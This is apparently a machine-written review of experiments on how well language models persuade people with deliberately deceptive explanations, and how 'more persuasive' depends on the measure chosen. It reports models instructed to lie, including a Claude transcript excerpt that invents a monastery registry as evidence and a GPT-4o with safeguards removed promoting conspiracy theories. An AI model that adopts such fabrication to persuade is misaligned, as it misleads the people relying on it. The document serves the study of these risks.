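# Deliberately deceptive AI explanations and whether people can resist them

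## Deceptive explanations and how their effect is measured

A deceptive explanation is an argument, written on instruction, that a false claim is true or that a true claim is false. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write such arguments easily and fluently. To find out how much harm this could do, researchers tell a model to argue for something false, show the argument to people, and measure how many believe it. The results so far conflict. In some experiments the false arguments convince people more than honest ones do, in others about equally, and in others clearly less. The results differ partly because the experiments do, and partly because researchers define and calculate "convincing" in different ways.

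*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined case in which someone doubts a headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis and asks an AI assistant about it. The assistant replies that vaccine makers use lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating mixtures), that these processes give off carbon monoxide, and that vaccine production therefore makes the climate problem worse. Manufacturers do use both processes to make vaccines, but there is no evidence that they add significantly to greenhouse gas emissions. A reader who checks the technical terms will find that they are genuine, and may be misled more than if the search had found nothing.

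Danry and colleagues also sort deceptive explanations by logical validity. An explanation is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its stated reasons were true, and invalid if the reasons only appear to support the conclusion. The vaccine story is arguably invalid because, even if both processes did emit carbon monoxide, some emissions would not establish a "leading cause".

An AI explanation is deceptive, rather than mistaken, when the model was instructed to argue for something false. A model that hallucinates, getting a fact wrong without being told to, can produce the same sentences, but no experimenter chose where its errors would fall. Training can also make output misleading without such an instruction, for instance when human feedback favours answers that match what users already believe. The word "deceptive" implies nothing about a model's intentions. Danry and colleagues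 generated their explanations by giving GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a headline and having it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…".

A false label with no explanation, such as "This is false" attached to a true headline, can mislead people who defer to the system. Danry and colleagues therefore showed some participants only the label and others the label with an explanation. The explanation's effect is how much more the second group's beliefs changed than the first group's.

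### Empty reasons at the copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether a reason can persuade people merely by being given. An experimenter approached 120 adults at a university copying machine in New York and asked to go first, giving no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). When the favour was small (the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person), 60% agreed with no reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the favour was large, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people handle small requests by habit, responding to the form of a reason, and consider its content when agreeing is more inconvenient.

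The data from the 1978 copier study are too weak to support the popular claim that any "because" will do. Each of the small-favour groups had 15 or 16 people. Gelman (2024), in the blog post *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, pooled the small and large favours and found that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11. Folkes's partial replication at copying machines, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that the content of the reason mattered: fewer people agreed to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick". Two further copier studies in the same paper failed to reproduce the 1978 result. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is much weaker than the popular claim.

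The AI research partly inherited the popular version of Langer's finding. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) took from Langer the premise that even poor explanations influence behaviour. The 2025 paper cites both Langer and Folkes for a similar point, though the abstract of Folkes's copier paper reads differently. The older work therefore supplies little more than a hypothesis, which researchers still have to test by comparing a bare label with one that includes reasons.

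### The common design

Most of the experiments have the same basic design. Researchers choose claims or questions with known answers so they can tell which arguments are false. They assign the model to argue for either the right or the wrong side. A judge, the person who reads the argument and decides what to believe, gives a rating before and after reading it. A control group gets no argument.

In a 2025 experiment, Danry and colleagues compared participants' beliefs before and after they received an AI's feedback. Participants rated each of 20 statements on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), received the feedback, and could then move the slider again. The slider started at their first rating, so participants who didn't answer again were recorded as unchanged. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues,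 2025) used a control group instead. Most participants took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question, while chatting with a persuader whom the researchers had secretly told which answer to push on each question. Another 180 people took the quiz alone and got 70.2% right.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this literature, treats before-and-after ratings and comparison with a control group as alternative ways to measure a direct effect. Without a control group, researchers can mistake other changes for persuasion, because people also revise their answers on a second look or shift them towards what they think the researcher wants. A control group alone gives only an average starting point, so researchers cannot tell which people changed their views. The survey also warns about indirect measures, such as asking people how good they found a message,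 because a high score does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

A between-subjects comparison gives different people different treatments, while a within-subjects comparison gives the same people all of them. Danry and colleagues varied the presence of an explanation between subjects and its honesty within subjects, so one participant received both true and false feedback from the same system. Varying honesty within subjects is efficient, but it also gives people a chance to notice that the source is unreliable. In a preregistered study, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, which keeps them from choosing afterwards whichever comparison came out well. Danry and colleagues preregistered their experiment, but they report that the comparison in their paper's title, between deceptive and honest explanations, was not preregistered.

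### Measures of persuasion

The compliance rate is the simplest measure:

compliance rate = questions on which the judge gives the answer the persuader argued for ÷ all questions on which the persuader argued

Compliance rates can be above zero even when arguments have no effect. On two-option questions, a judge who ignores every argument and is right 70% of the time will "comply" with an honest persuader on 70% of questions and with a deceptive one on 30%. High compliance with honest arguments may therefore reflect little more than what people already knew.

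Belief change uses the ratings:

belief change = rating after the argument − rating before it

Researchers usually count a shift towards the persuader's side as positive. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of personalised persuasion by language models, does this and also reports the probability that a person moves in the intended direction by any amount. The two measures can give different impressions. Written arguments from a model moved ratings by an average of 0.72 points, on a scale where 4 was neutral, but only 45.9% of readers moved in the intended direction. Danry and colleagues instead report the absolute difference between the ratings before and after. Taken literally, this counts people as persuaded even when an argument moves them away from the persuader's side.

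Where there is a control group, the natural measure is accuracy:

accuracy against control = accuracy of judges who saw the argument − accuracy of judges who did not, on the same questions

The sign should come out positive for honest arguments and negative for deceptive ones, and researchers then compare the sizes.

The last of these measures corrects for where the judge began:

share of available room = shift the argument produced ÷ largest shift possible from the starting point

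Economists have long used a similar measure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, report a "persuasion rate", which divides the effect of a message by the share of people who received it and again by the share who were not already doing what it urged. Suppose get-out-the-vote letters raise turnout by one percentage point. If the letters reached 10% of voters, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which studies language models persuading one another, applies the idea to ratings from 1 to 5. When the persuader is pushing towards 5, a move from 4 to 5 scores 1 because it covers the whole remaining distance, while a move from 2 to 3 scores a third because it covers one of the three remaining points.

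### Why "more persuasive" can change with the measure

Suppose a hypothetical judge answers 70% of two-option questions correctly without help, which is close to the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' control group. Honest arguments can raise that score by at most 30 points, while deceptive ones can lower it by up to 70. In this example, honest arguments raise the judge's accuracy to 90% and deceptive ones lower it to 40%.

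| Measure | Honest argument | Deceptive argument | More persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 90% | 60% | Honest |
| Shift in accuracy | 20 points | 30 points | Deceptive |
| Share of available room | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% | 30 ÷ 70 = 43% | Honest |

The judge and the answers are the same in every row. A researcher who reported the shift in accuracy would conclude that deceptive explanations have a larger effect than honest ones, and one who reported either of the other measures would conclude the opposite.

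When most answers start out correct, a deceptive argument has more answers to change, so it produces a larger raw shift than an equally persuasive honest one. Suppose 70% of answers start out correct and each kind of argument wins over 40% of the answers not already on its side. The honest argument then gains 12 percentage points (40% of 30) and the deceptive one gains 28 (40% of 70). The same applies to ratings. Someone who rates a false headline 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move three points towards believing it but only one point away.

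Raw points are the right measure for estimating harm, since losing 30 points of accuracy is a real loss however far accuracy could have fallen. The share of available room is a fairer measure of whether truth has an advantage in persuading people, but it is unreliable near the top of the scale, where little room remains. For a judge who starts at 95%, a gain of three points uses 60% of the room, and two or three careless clicks could produce it. Economists use a similar measure, the persuasion rate. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal persuasion rate as the probability that someone acts after a message, given that they would not have acted without it, and shows that the usual formula often overstates it.

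### Discernment and the acceptance threshold

The measures so far concern how far an argument moves someone. A different question arises when a judge sees a mixture of right and wrong answers and must accept or reject each one, as people do when they check an AI system's work. The error that matters most there is false acceptance:

false acceptance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

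A judge can drive this to zero by rejecting everything, so the rate means little without its counterpart, the share of right answers accepted. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, combines the two rates into one number for how well the judge tells right from wrong and another for how readily the judge says yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. With "accepting a right answer" in place of detecting a signal, they are:

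d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

c = −½ [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Discernment, d′, is zero when the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger values mean the judge is better at telling them apart. The acceptance threshold, c, is negative for a judge inclined to accept answers and positive for one inclined to reject them.

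In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the judge accepts 93.32% of right answers and 30.85% of wrong ones. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. If c rises to +0.5 and d′ stays at 2, the judge becomes warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge now accepts about 7% of wrong answers, down from 31%, but also only 69% of right answers, down from 93%. If half the answers are right, overall accuracy is 81% in both cases.

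In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke make a similar criticism of research on protecting people from misinformation: a study that measures only how well people spot false items cannot detect whether they have also begun to reject true ones. They also object to the common fix of subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones. Subtracting acceptance rates causes a similar problem. If the same judge's threshold is raised to 1.5, acceptance falls to 31% of right answers and under 1% of wrong ones. The difference between the two rates drops from 62 percentage points to 30, although d′ is still 2.

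These formulas assume that how right an answer seems to the judge follows one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the judge's threshold. In a short experiment, a judge might also reject all five wrong answers, which gives a false acceptance rate of 0%, for which z is minus infinity. One standard correction is to add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total before computing the rates.

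When claims are political, measuring only discernment and threshold can miss people's tendency to accept what fits their existing views. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats this tendency as a separate factor. Someone who has it is lenient towards headlines that fit their views and strict towards those that don't, and a single value of the threshold c averages the two.

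## Experiments with written explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, ran an experiment with 128 people and 14 news headlines. Participants rated each headline on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", read an explanation written by GPT-3, and rated the headline again. Some explanations argued for the correct verdict and some for the wrong one, and participants did not know which they were reading. The researchers told some participants that a human fact-checker had written the explanations and told others that an AI fact-checking system had.

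The researchers converted the ratings into a weighted accuracy score, so the percentages below are averages of ratings, not the share of headlines people got right. Before reading any explanations, participants scored 53.1% on true headlines and 62.7% on false ones. The table gives their scores afterwards. Its last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Headline | Explanation | Before | After | Shift | Share of available room |
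|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Honest ("TRUE because…") | 53.1% | 83.9% | +30.8 | 30.8 ÷ 46.9 = 66% |
| False | Honest ("FALSE because…") | 62.7% | 79.3% | +16.6 | 16.6 ÷ 37.3 = 45% |
| True | Deceptive ("FALSE because…") | 53.1% | 41.7% | −11.4 | 11.4 ÷ 53.1 = 21% |
| False | Deceptive ("TRUE because…") | 62.7% | 25.8% | −36.9 | 36.9 ÷ 62.7 = 59% |

Averaged over true and false headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24, so "just as convincing" is a fair description of the raw shifts. But because people started a little above the middle of the scale, accuracy could fall further than it could rise. Honest explanations produced about 56% of the largest possible increase, and deceptive ones about 42% of the largest possible decrease.

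Explanations changed accuracy more when they argued that a headline was true (by 31 points if honest and 37 if deceptive) than when they argued that it was false (17 and 11), a difference the averages don't show. Among explanations arguing for the same verdict, the honest ones produced a larger share of the maximum possible change in accuracy (66% against 59% for "true", 45% against 21% for "false"). With 14 headlines, a few unusually good or bad explanations could account for much of these differences.

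The statistics are weak. Danry and colleagues inferred "just as convincing" from the fact that deceptive explanations significantly lowered accuracy, not from a test of whether deceptive and honest explanations had equal effects. They used two-sample t-tests, which treat all 1,792 judgments as independent, although each person supplied 14 of them. One of the test statistics also looks too large for the sample. For the gap between true and false headlines before any explanation, the paper gives a t of 9.87, but the published means and standard deviations imply about 5.5 at most.

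Accuracy was almost the same whether the fact-checker was presented as human (56.1% on average) or as AI (57.6%). A more serious gap in the design is that no group saw the verdict without the reasons, so the reasons may have had no effect beyond that of the verdict.

### The larger experiment

The same researchers then ran a larger study that included a label-only group. It appeared as a preprint by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, and then in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

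The researchers generated the explanations by first showing GPT-3 twelve examples from a public dataset of short statements, each paired with reasons taken from reports by journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. GPT-3 then wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked these by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated words, and kept the highest-ranked. Following instruction from a professional fact-checker, each author independently checked the facts and judged whether the stated reasons supported the verdict. The team dropped explanations that failed the fact check for their condition (honest or deceptive), then removed others at random until the numbers of logically valid and invalid explanations were roughly equal. That left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two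 sets did not differ detectably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

The preprint lists all the texts, which vary in quality. One false headline said that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, and the deceptive explanation supported it by describing a photograph of the execution. Another headline correctly reported that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force, and the deceptive explanation simply denied that the House had ever considered such a bill. The honest explanations always gave the correct verdict, but they were often no better, because their reasons could be irrelevant or partly wrong. One rejected the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize on the ground that Barack Obama won it in 2009. Another called Jens Stoltenberg NATO's deputy secretary-general when he was its secretary-general.

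Of the people who rated headlines on the 1-to-5 slider, 289 saw only a label and 300 saw the label with an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive, and the researchers revealed this only at the end.

The preprint, with 1,192 participants, and the CHI paper, with 589, report the same experiment and should be counted once in any tally of the evidence. The experiment had a headline half with 589 people and a trivia half with 610, or 1,199 in all. The preprint's total excludes a few who failed an attention check, although its regressions still use the larger number. In the CHI version, Danry and colleagues report only the headline half, in which 589 people each rated 20 statements, giving the 11,780 observations in the abstract. The methods section also mentions "23,840 observations from 589 participants", but 23,840 is the preprint's total, left over from that version.

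### Reading the regression

The main analysis is a regression that estimates the average final rating from three yes-or-no facts (whether the headline was true, whether the feedback included an explanation, and whether the feedback was deceptive) and their combinations. Danry and colleagues report that an incorrect label with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72, and that adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72.

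The figures for true headlines are too large because they come from misreading the regression. The coefficient of −0.72 is the difference between the explanation's effect on true headlines and its effect on false ones, so the effect on true headlines is the sum of the two coefficients, 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40. For the same reason, the false label without an explanation lowered ratings of true headlines by 1.01 (0.71 − 1.72) relative to a correct label, rather than by 1.72. The +0.32 and −0.40 are also relative to correct labels, since they measure how much more an explanation added to a wrong label than to a correct one.

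It is easier to add up the coefficients and look at the average final ratings they imply:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Deceptive explanations moved ratings about a quarter of a point further than wrong labels alone, raising them for false headlines and lowering them for true ones. This effect is modest on a scale that spans four points, and the wrong labels accounted for most of the total shift. But it was enough to reverse the order of the ratings. People who saw only wrong labels still rated true headlines slightly above false ones, while people who also read the deceptive explanations rated false headlines higher.

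The comparison in the paper's title is based on a different outcome, the absolute size of each person's change. Honest explanations changed ratings by an average of 0.54 points on true headlines and 0.39 on false ones. Deceptive explanations changed them by 0.94 and 0.68 points, which is 0.40 and 0.29 more. (The published table labels these two columns "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", apparently by mistake, since their observations add up to 6,000, the number of ratings from the 300 people who read explanations of headlines.) The title also uses the phrase "more often", but the analysis measures how much people changed their beliefs, not how many people did.

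### Did deception really beat honesty?

The comparison between deceptive and honest explanations deserves a harder look than the results that Danry and colleagues had preregistered.

The absolute measure also counts people who moved away from the AI's side, but the published figures imply that hardly anyone did. After a deceptive explanation, false headlines averaged 2.64, and ratings had moved by 0.68. If all of that movement was toward the AI's side, people started at 1.96. After an honest explanation, the same headlines averaged 1.61 with a movement of 0.39, which implies a start of 2.00. For true headlines, the two estimates are 3.30 and 3.23. The starting points should match because honest and deceptive feedback went to comparable headlines and people, and they very nearly do.

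People's starting ratings are a bigger problem. They began at about 2.0 on false headlines and 3.3 on true ones, so people leaned towards the right answer before the AI gave any feedback. Deceptive explanations always pushed ratings in the opposite direction, where they had more room to move.

| Headline | Explanation | Change | Room | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (start about 2.0) | Honest, pushing towards 1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 39% |
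| False (start about 2.0) | Deceptive, pushing towards 5 | 0.68 | 3.0 | 23% |
| True (start about 3.3) | Honest, pushing towards 5 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 32% |
| True (start about 3.3) | Deceptive, pushing towards 1 | 0.94 | 2.3 | 41% |

By this measure, deceptive explanations lose their advantage, because both they and honest explanations produced roughly a third of the change they could have. Deceptive explanations did better on true headlines, and honest ones did better on false headlines. These shares are rough because they come from rounded averages, and honest explanations of false headlines had only one point of possible change. They are still precise enough to show that the published result depends on the choice of measure.

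In this experiment, explanations arguing "false" produced a larger share of the maximum possible shift than explanations arguing "true", the reverse of the 2022 pattern. I would not rely on the direction effect in either study, because it probably reflects which headlines and texts happened to pass the filter.

If the label-only group started from the same ratings, a correct label moved ratings by about 0.3 points on both true and false headlines, while a wrong label moved them by about 0.4 points on false headlines and 0.7 on true ones. Wrong labels therefore changed ratings more than correct ones, even without an explanation. Adding an explanation, honest or deceptive, closed 10% of the remaining distance on false headlines. On true headlines, honest explanations closed 11% and deceptive ones 16%.

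Danry and colleagues also suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotion, which partly explain why false news spreads further than true news. They did not measure novelty or emotion, and a bare "This is FALSE" has little of either. Novelty may still play some part, since people in the conversations studied in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reported hearing more new information from an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory than from one arguing against it.

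According to the methods section, the regression treats each participant's 20 ratings as independent. The table captions instead describe standard errors clustered by participant and by headline, which allow for repeated ratings. The reported standard errors of 0.08 for true headlines and 0.10 for false ones support the captions, since independent ratings would give about 0.03 and 0.04.

The estimate of 0.29 comes from only 11 pairs of texts, because 11 of the 28 headlines were false and each had a single deceptive explanation. Clustering the standard errors does not make up for having so few headlines, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are so few clusters. A different set of headlines could give a noticeably different estimate, however many people rated them.

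Danry and colleagues argue that their automatic filter avoided selection bias, but they then checked every remaining text by hand and discarded those that did not fit. They wanted to see what deceptive explanations could do at their best, and a propagandist would presumably also pick the best drafts. Because of this selection, the results do not show how often GPT-3's unfiltered output would have misled anyone.

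### The trivia half

The other 610 participants rated trivia statements, such as the claim that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. Danry and colleagues report these results in the preprint's supplementary material, and they are quite different from the headline results. A wrong label alone was very effective. People rated false statements 2.29 on average after a correct label and 3.48 after a wrong one, and adding a deceptive explanation left the average at 3.47. For true statements, the wrong label lowered the average from 3.81 to 2.43, and adding the explanation lowered it to 2.25. Neither change from adding the explanation was statistically significant.

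The researchers guess that people care less about trivia, so they accept a verdict without reasons, whereas news is more personal and takes more persuading. A simpler cause may be that the trivia explanations were weaker. Many just replace one unsupported fact with another, for example by saying the Empire State Building has 44 elevators, which adds little to "This is FALSE". People may also have been less able to dispute a wrong label on trivia, since they reported knowing less about the false trivia statements than about the false headlines.

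The difference between news and trivia is uncertain. For false trivia statements, the estimated extra effect of the explanation was 0.01 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.3. The estimate for news headlines was 0.32, which is also uncertain, and the researchers did not test whether the two estimates differed. The trivia results do show that a confident wrong label can mislead people badly without an explanation.

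### Similar experiments with newer models

Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, which they describe as the most advanced language model available at the time. Several generations of models have replaced it since. Their results show that even clumsy text could mislead people, but they can't be used to estimate the effect of a current model's explanations. The effect of deception may not have grown, since a better model also writes better honest explanations. Nobody appears to have repeated the headline experiment with a 2025 or 2026 model. The most similar studies either measure something different or use wrong answers from a different source.

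The closest study is *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), in which an attacker leaves the AI's wrong answer unchanged and controls only how the explanation presents it. More than 200 people saw correct answers with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with "adversarial" ones, across subjects including medicine, business, law and mathematics. The study varied the explanations' reasoning, evidence, tone and format. Participants reported nearly identical trust in the ordinary and adversarial explanations, which echoes the 2022 finding that deceptive explanations were "just as convincing."

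Equal trust is worrying for anyone relying on readers to catch errors, because readers trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. But trust ratings collected afterward don't measure what people believed beforehand, so they can't be used to calculate how much the explanations changed belief, or what share of the possible change that was. Fan and colleagues found that trust on each task depended mainly on the explanation in front of the participant, with little carryover from earlier tasks, although repeatedly catching bad explanations gradually reduced trust. If the same was true in the older GPT-3 study, where each person got both honest and deceptive feedback, growing suspicion probably did little to weaken the effects over 20 statements.

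Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, studied AI explanations that were unintentionally wrong. In their system, several copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, debate whether a claim is true using evidence retrieved from Wikipedia, and a panel of other copies decides. They tested it on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined between January and June 2025, after the model's training data ended. The system got 349 right and 99 wrong. When it was right, its debate transcripts changed people's beliefs about as much as fact-checks written by Snopes's professional editors. When it was wrong, its explanations could reinforce people's misconceptions, even when those people also read an accurate explanation written by a human.

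Such unintended errors may matter more in practice than instructed deception. Users have good reason to trust a fact-checking tool that is right 78% of the time, and its wrong answers have the same format and tone as its right ones.

An older study raises doubts about whether explanations help people when an AI is often wrong. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people questions about a passage of text, together with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants also got an explanation, such as a paragraph from ChatGPT or a copy of the passage with the supposedly important words highlighted. Two control groups that got no explanation scored higher than the group that read ChatGPT's explanations, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. People who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with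 the explanations, tended to do worse. Unlike people judging headlines, these participants could usually find the right answer by reading the passage.

A single written message from a newer model can still persuade people, at least when it is accurate. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories and found that one message tailored to the reader also reduced belief.

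## Experiments with live conversation

A chatbot can respond when someone doubts its explanation, whereas a written explanation is the same for every reader. In the experiments below, people exchange messages with a model without knowing which side it was assigned, and they can question it or ask for evidence before they decide.

### A quiz with money at stake

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans in February 2025 for the quiz described earlier, 888 to take it and 354 to act as human persuaders. Quiz takers outside the control group chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

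Some questions were true-or-false trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. The rest asked for forecasts two weeks ahead, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher than it was that day. Participants had two to three minutes to chat about each question.

Everyone received £5. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders and the 75 most accurate quiz takers each got another £10. Both sides therefore had a reason to try, although only about one in seven persuaders could win the bonus.

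Claude's instructions described the quiz as a role-playing game to which the quiz taker had consented. They allowed Claude to lie and told it to always claim that it was steering towards the right answer. In one chat, the question was whether "Luther" was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude argued that it was and mentioned historical documents that called him Luther Martin. When the quiz taker asked which ones, Claude cited the registry of an Augustinian monastery in Erfurt, which supposedly listed him as "Brother Luther".

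The last two columns of the table compare each group with the people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2% right.

| Persuader | Argued for | Compliance rate | Accuracy | Shift in accuracy | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 | 12.2 ÷ 29.8 = 41% |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 | 15.1 ÷ 70.2 = 22% |
| Paid human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 | 7.8 ÷ 29.8 = 26% |
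| Paid human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 | 7.8 ÷ 70.2 = 11% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, even though 91% of the people paired with it guessed that they were talking to an AI. Its lead in compliance was 10.3 points when it argued for wrong answers and 3.5 points when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues link the lead partly to Claude's heavier use of emphatic words such as "definitely".

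Claude raised the error rate by about half. Most people resisted its wrong answers, but 45.7% complied, whereas people working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time.

Compliance and accuracy don't match exactly, mainly because of the forecasting questions. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the researchers gave human and AI persuaders the recent trend and, when scoring compliance, treated its continuation as the right answer. Two weeks later, they scored accuracy by what had happened, and four of the 18 trends had not continued. An argument against the trend was "deceptive" only in the sense that the persuader was told to argue for the less likely outcome.

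### Opposite headlines from the same quiz

As in the earlier hypothetical example, whether AI is better at misleading people or at informing them depends on the measure. Claude's deception changed accuracy by more points than its honesty did, but honesty achieved nearly twice as large a share of the maximum possible change.

By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the 2.9-point difference behind the first headline is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The evidence for the second headline is stronger, because the difference between the two shares is about three times its standard error.

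The raw comparison also depends on 12 easy questions, which more than 90% of people working alone had answered correctly. When Liu and colleagues dropped these questions in one check, honest persuasion raised accuracy by 15.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9, reversing which effect was larger. Honest advice could do little to improve accuracy on the easy questions, but the averages with and without them imply that people chose the wrong answer on roughly 30% of them when Claude argued for it.

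Honest persuasion's advantage over deception, measured as a share of the possible change in accuracy, is larger when the forecasts are left out. On trivia and invented-answer questions alone, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points when honest and lowered it by about 19 when deceptive. People working alone scored between 77% and 80% on these questions, so honest persuasion achieved more than 60% of the largest possible gain, and deceptive persuasion caused about a quarter of the largest possible loss. Claude talked people out of the fact-based answers 40% of the time, but the published averages imply a figure of about 57% for forecasts, where people had little knowledge to help them resist.

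Liu and colleagues acknowledge the unequal room and recommend questions that people get right about half the time.

### The DeepSeek follow-up

Liu and colleagues then ran a second study with 559 people and DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories, some of them true. People working alone got 75.3% right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for right answers and fell to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. Deception changed accuracy by about twice as many points as honesty did (17.5 against 8.3). But honesty again had the larger effect relative to the maximum possible, producing 34% of the possible gain, while deception produced 23% of the possible drop.

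The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human results from the first study, using only the two question types the studies shared. In this comparison, 34.7% of answers followed DeepSeek's wrong advice and 28.2% followed the humans' wrong advice. The difference for right advice was not significant. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies, so differences between the samples could account for some of the gap. The evidence that DeepSeek misleads people more effectively than paid humans do is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can mislead them.

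### Harder questions and a weaker advantage for truth

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions much closer to the recommended difficulty. The researchers wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and a trial group of 90 students got 47% of them right. In four experiments, participants answered the questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again.

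Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave models little advantage, and only when people were already very confident in their answers. In the first experiment, 40 students discussed a final question, one they had felt least sure about, with a model that had been right in all four earlier conversations. Their confidence moved towards the model's side by about 45 points on average, and by 46 points among the 24 whose model was now arguing for the wrong answer. These are small groups of undergraduates, so the similarity is only suggestive.

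Prior knowledge helps explain the quiz results. People who know something about a question can check an argument against what they know, and an honest argument will tend to agree with it. On a probability puzzle or a forecast, they have much less to check against, and a fluent wrong argument may seem as good as a right one.

People also had trouble noticing that an advisor was always wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. In Liu and colleagues' study, quiz takers also got no feedback, but they followed both models' wrong answers somewhat less often as the quiz went on.

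### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Quiz answers rarely matter much to people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, on beliefs that matter more. An earlier version is cited above as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The figures here come from the July 2026 version.

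Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained their doubts. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory. In most conversations, the participant sent four or five messages, and the median length was five to ten minutes. An AI model with web access fact-checked the theories and classified 91% as false and 2% as true, so arguing for them was nearly always deceptive.

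Choosing undecided people largely solves the problem of unequal room for change, because their belief could move a long way in either direction. For the same reason, the results don't show whether a model could persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory.

The table gives the average change in belief in the first three experiments, all with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Model | People | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
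|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, promoting a theory worked about as well as debunking it. The difference in the first was 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0), so any advantage for either side is probably small. Belief started at about 55, so arguing for the theory moved people about 30% of the way to the top of the scale, and arguing against it moved them about 22% of the way to the bottom. By that measure, truth had no advantage, unlike in the quiz.

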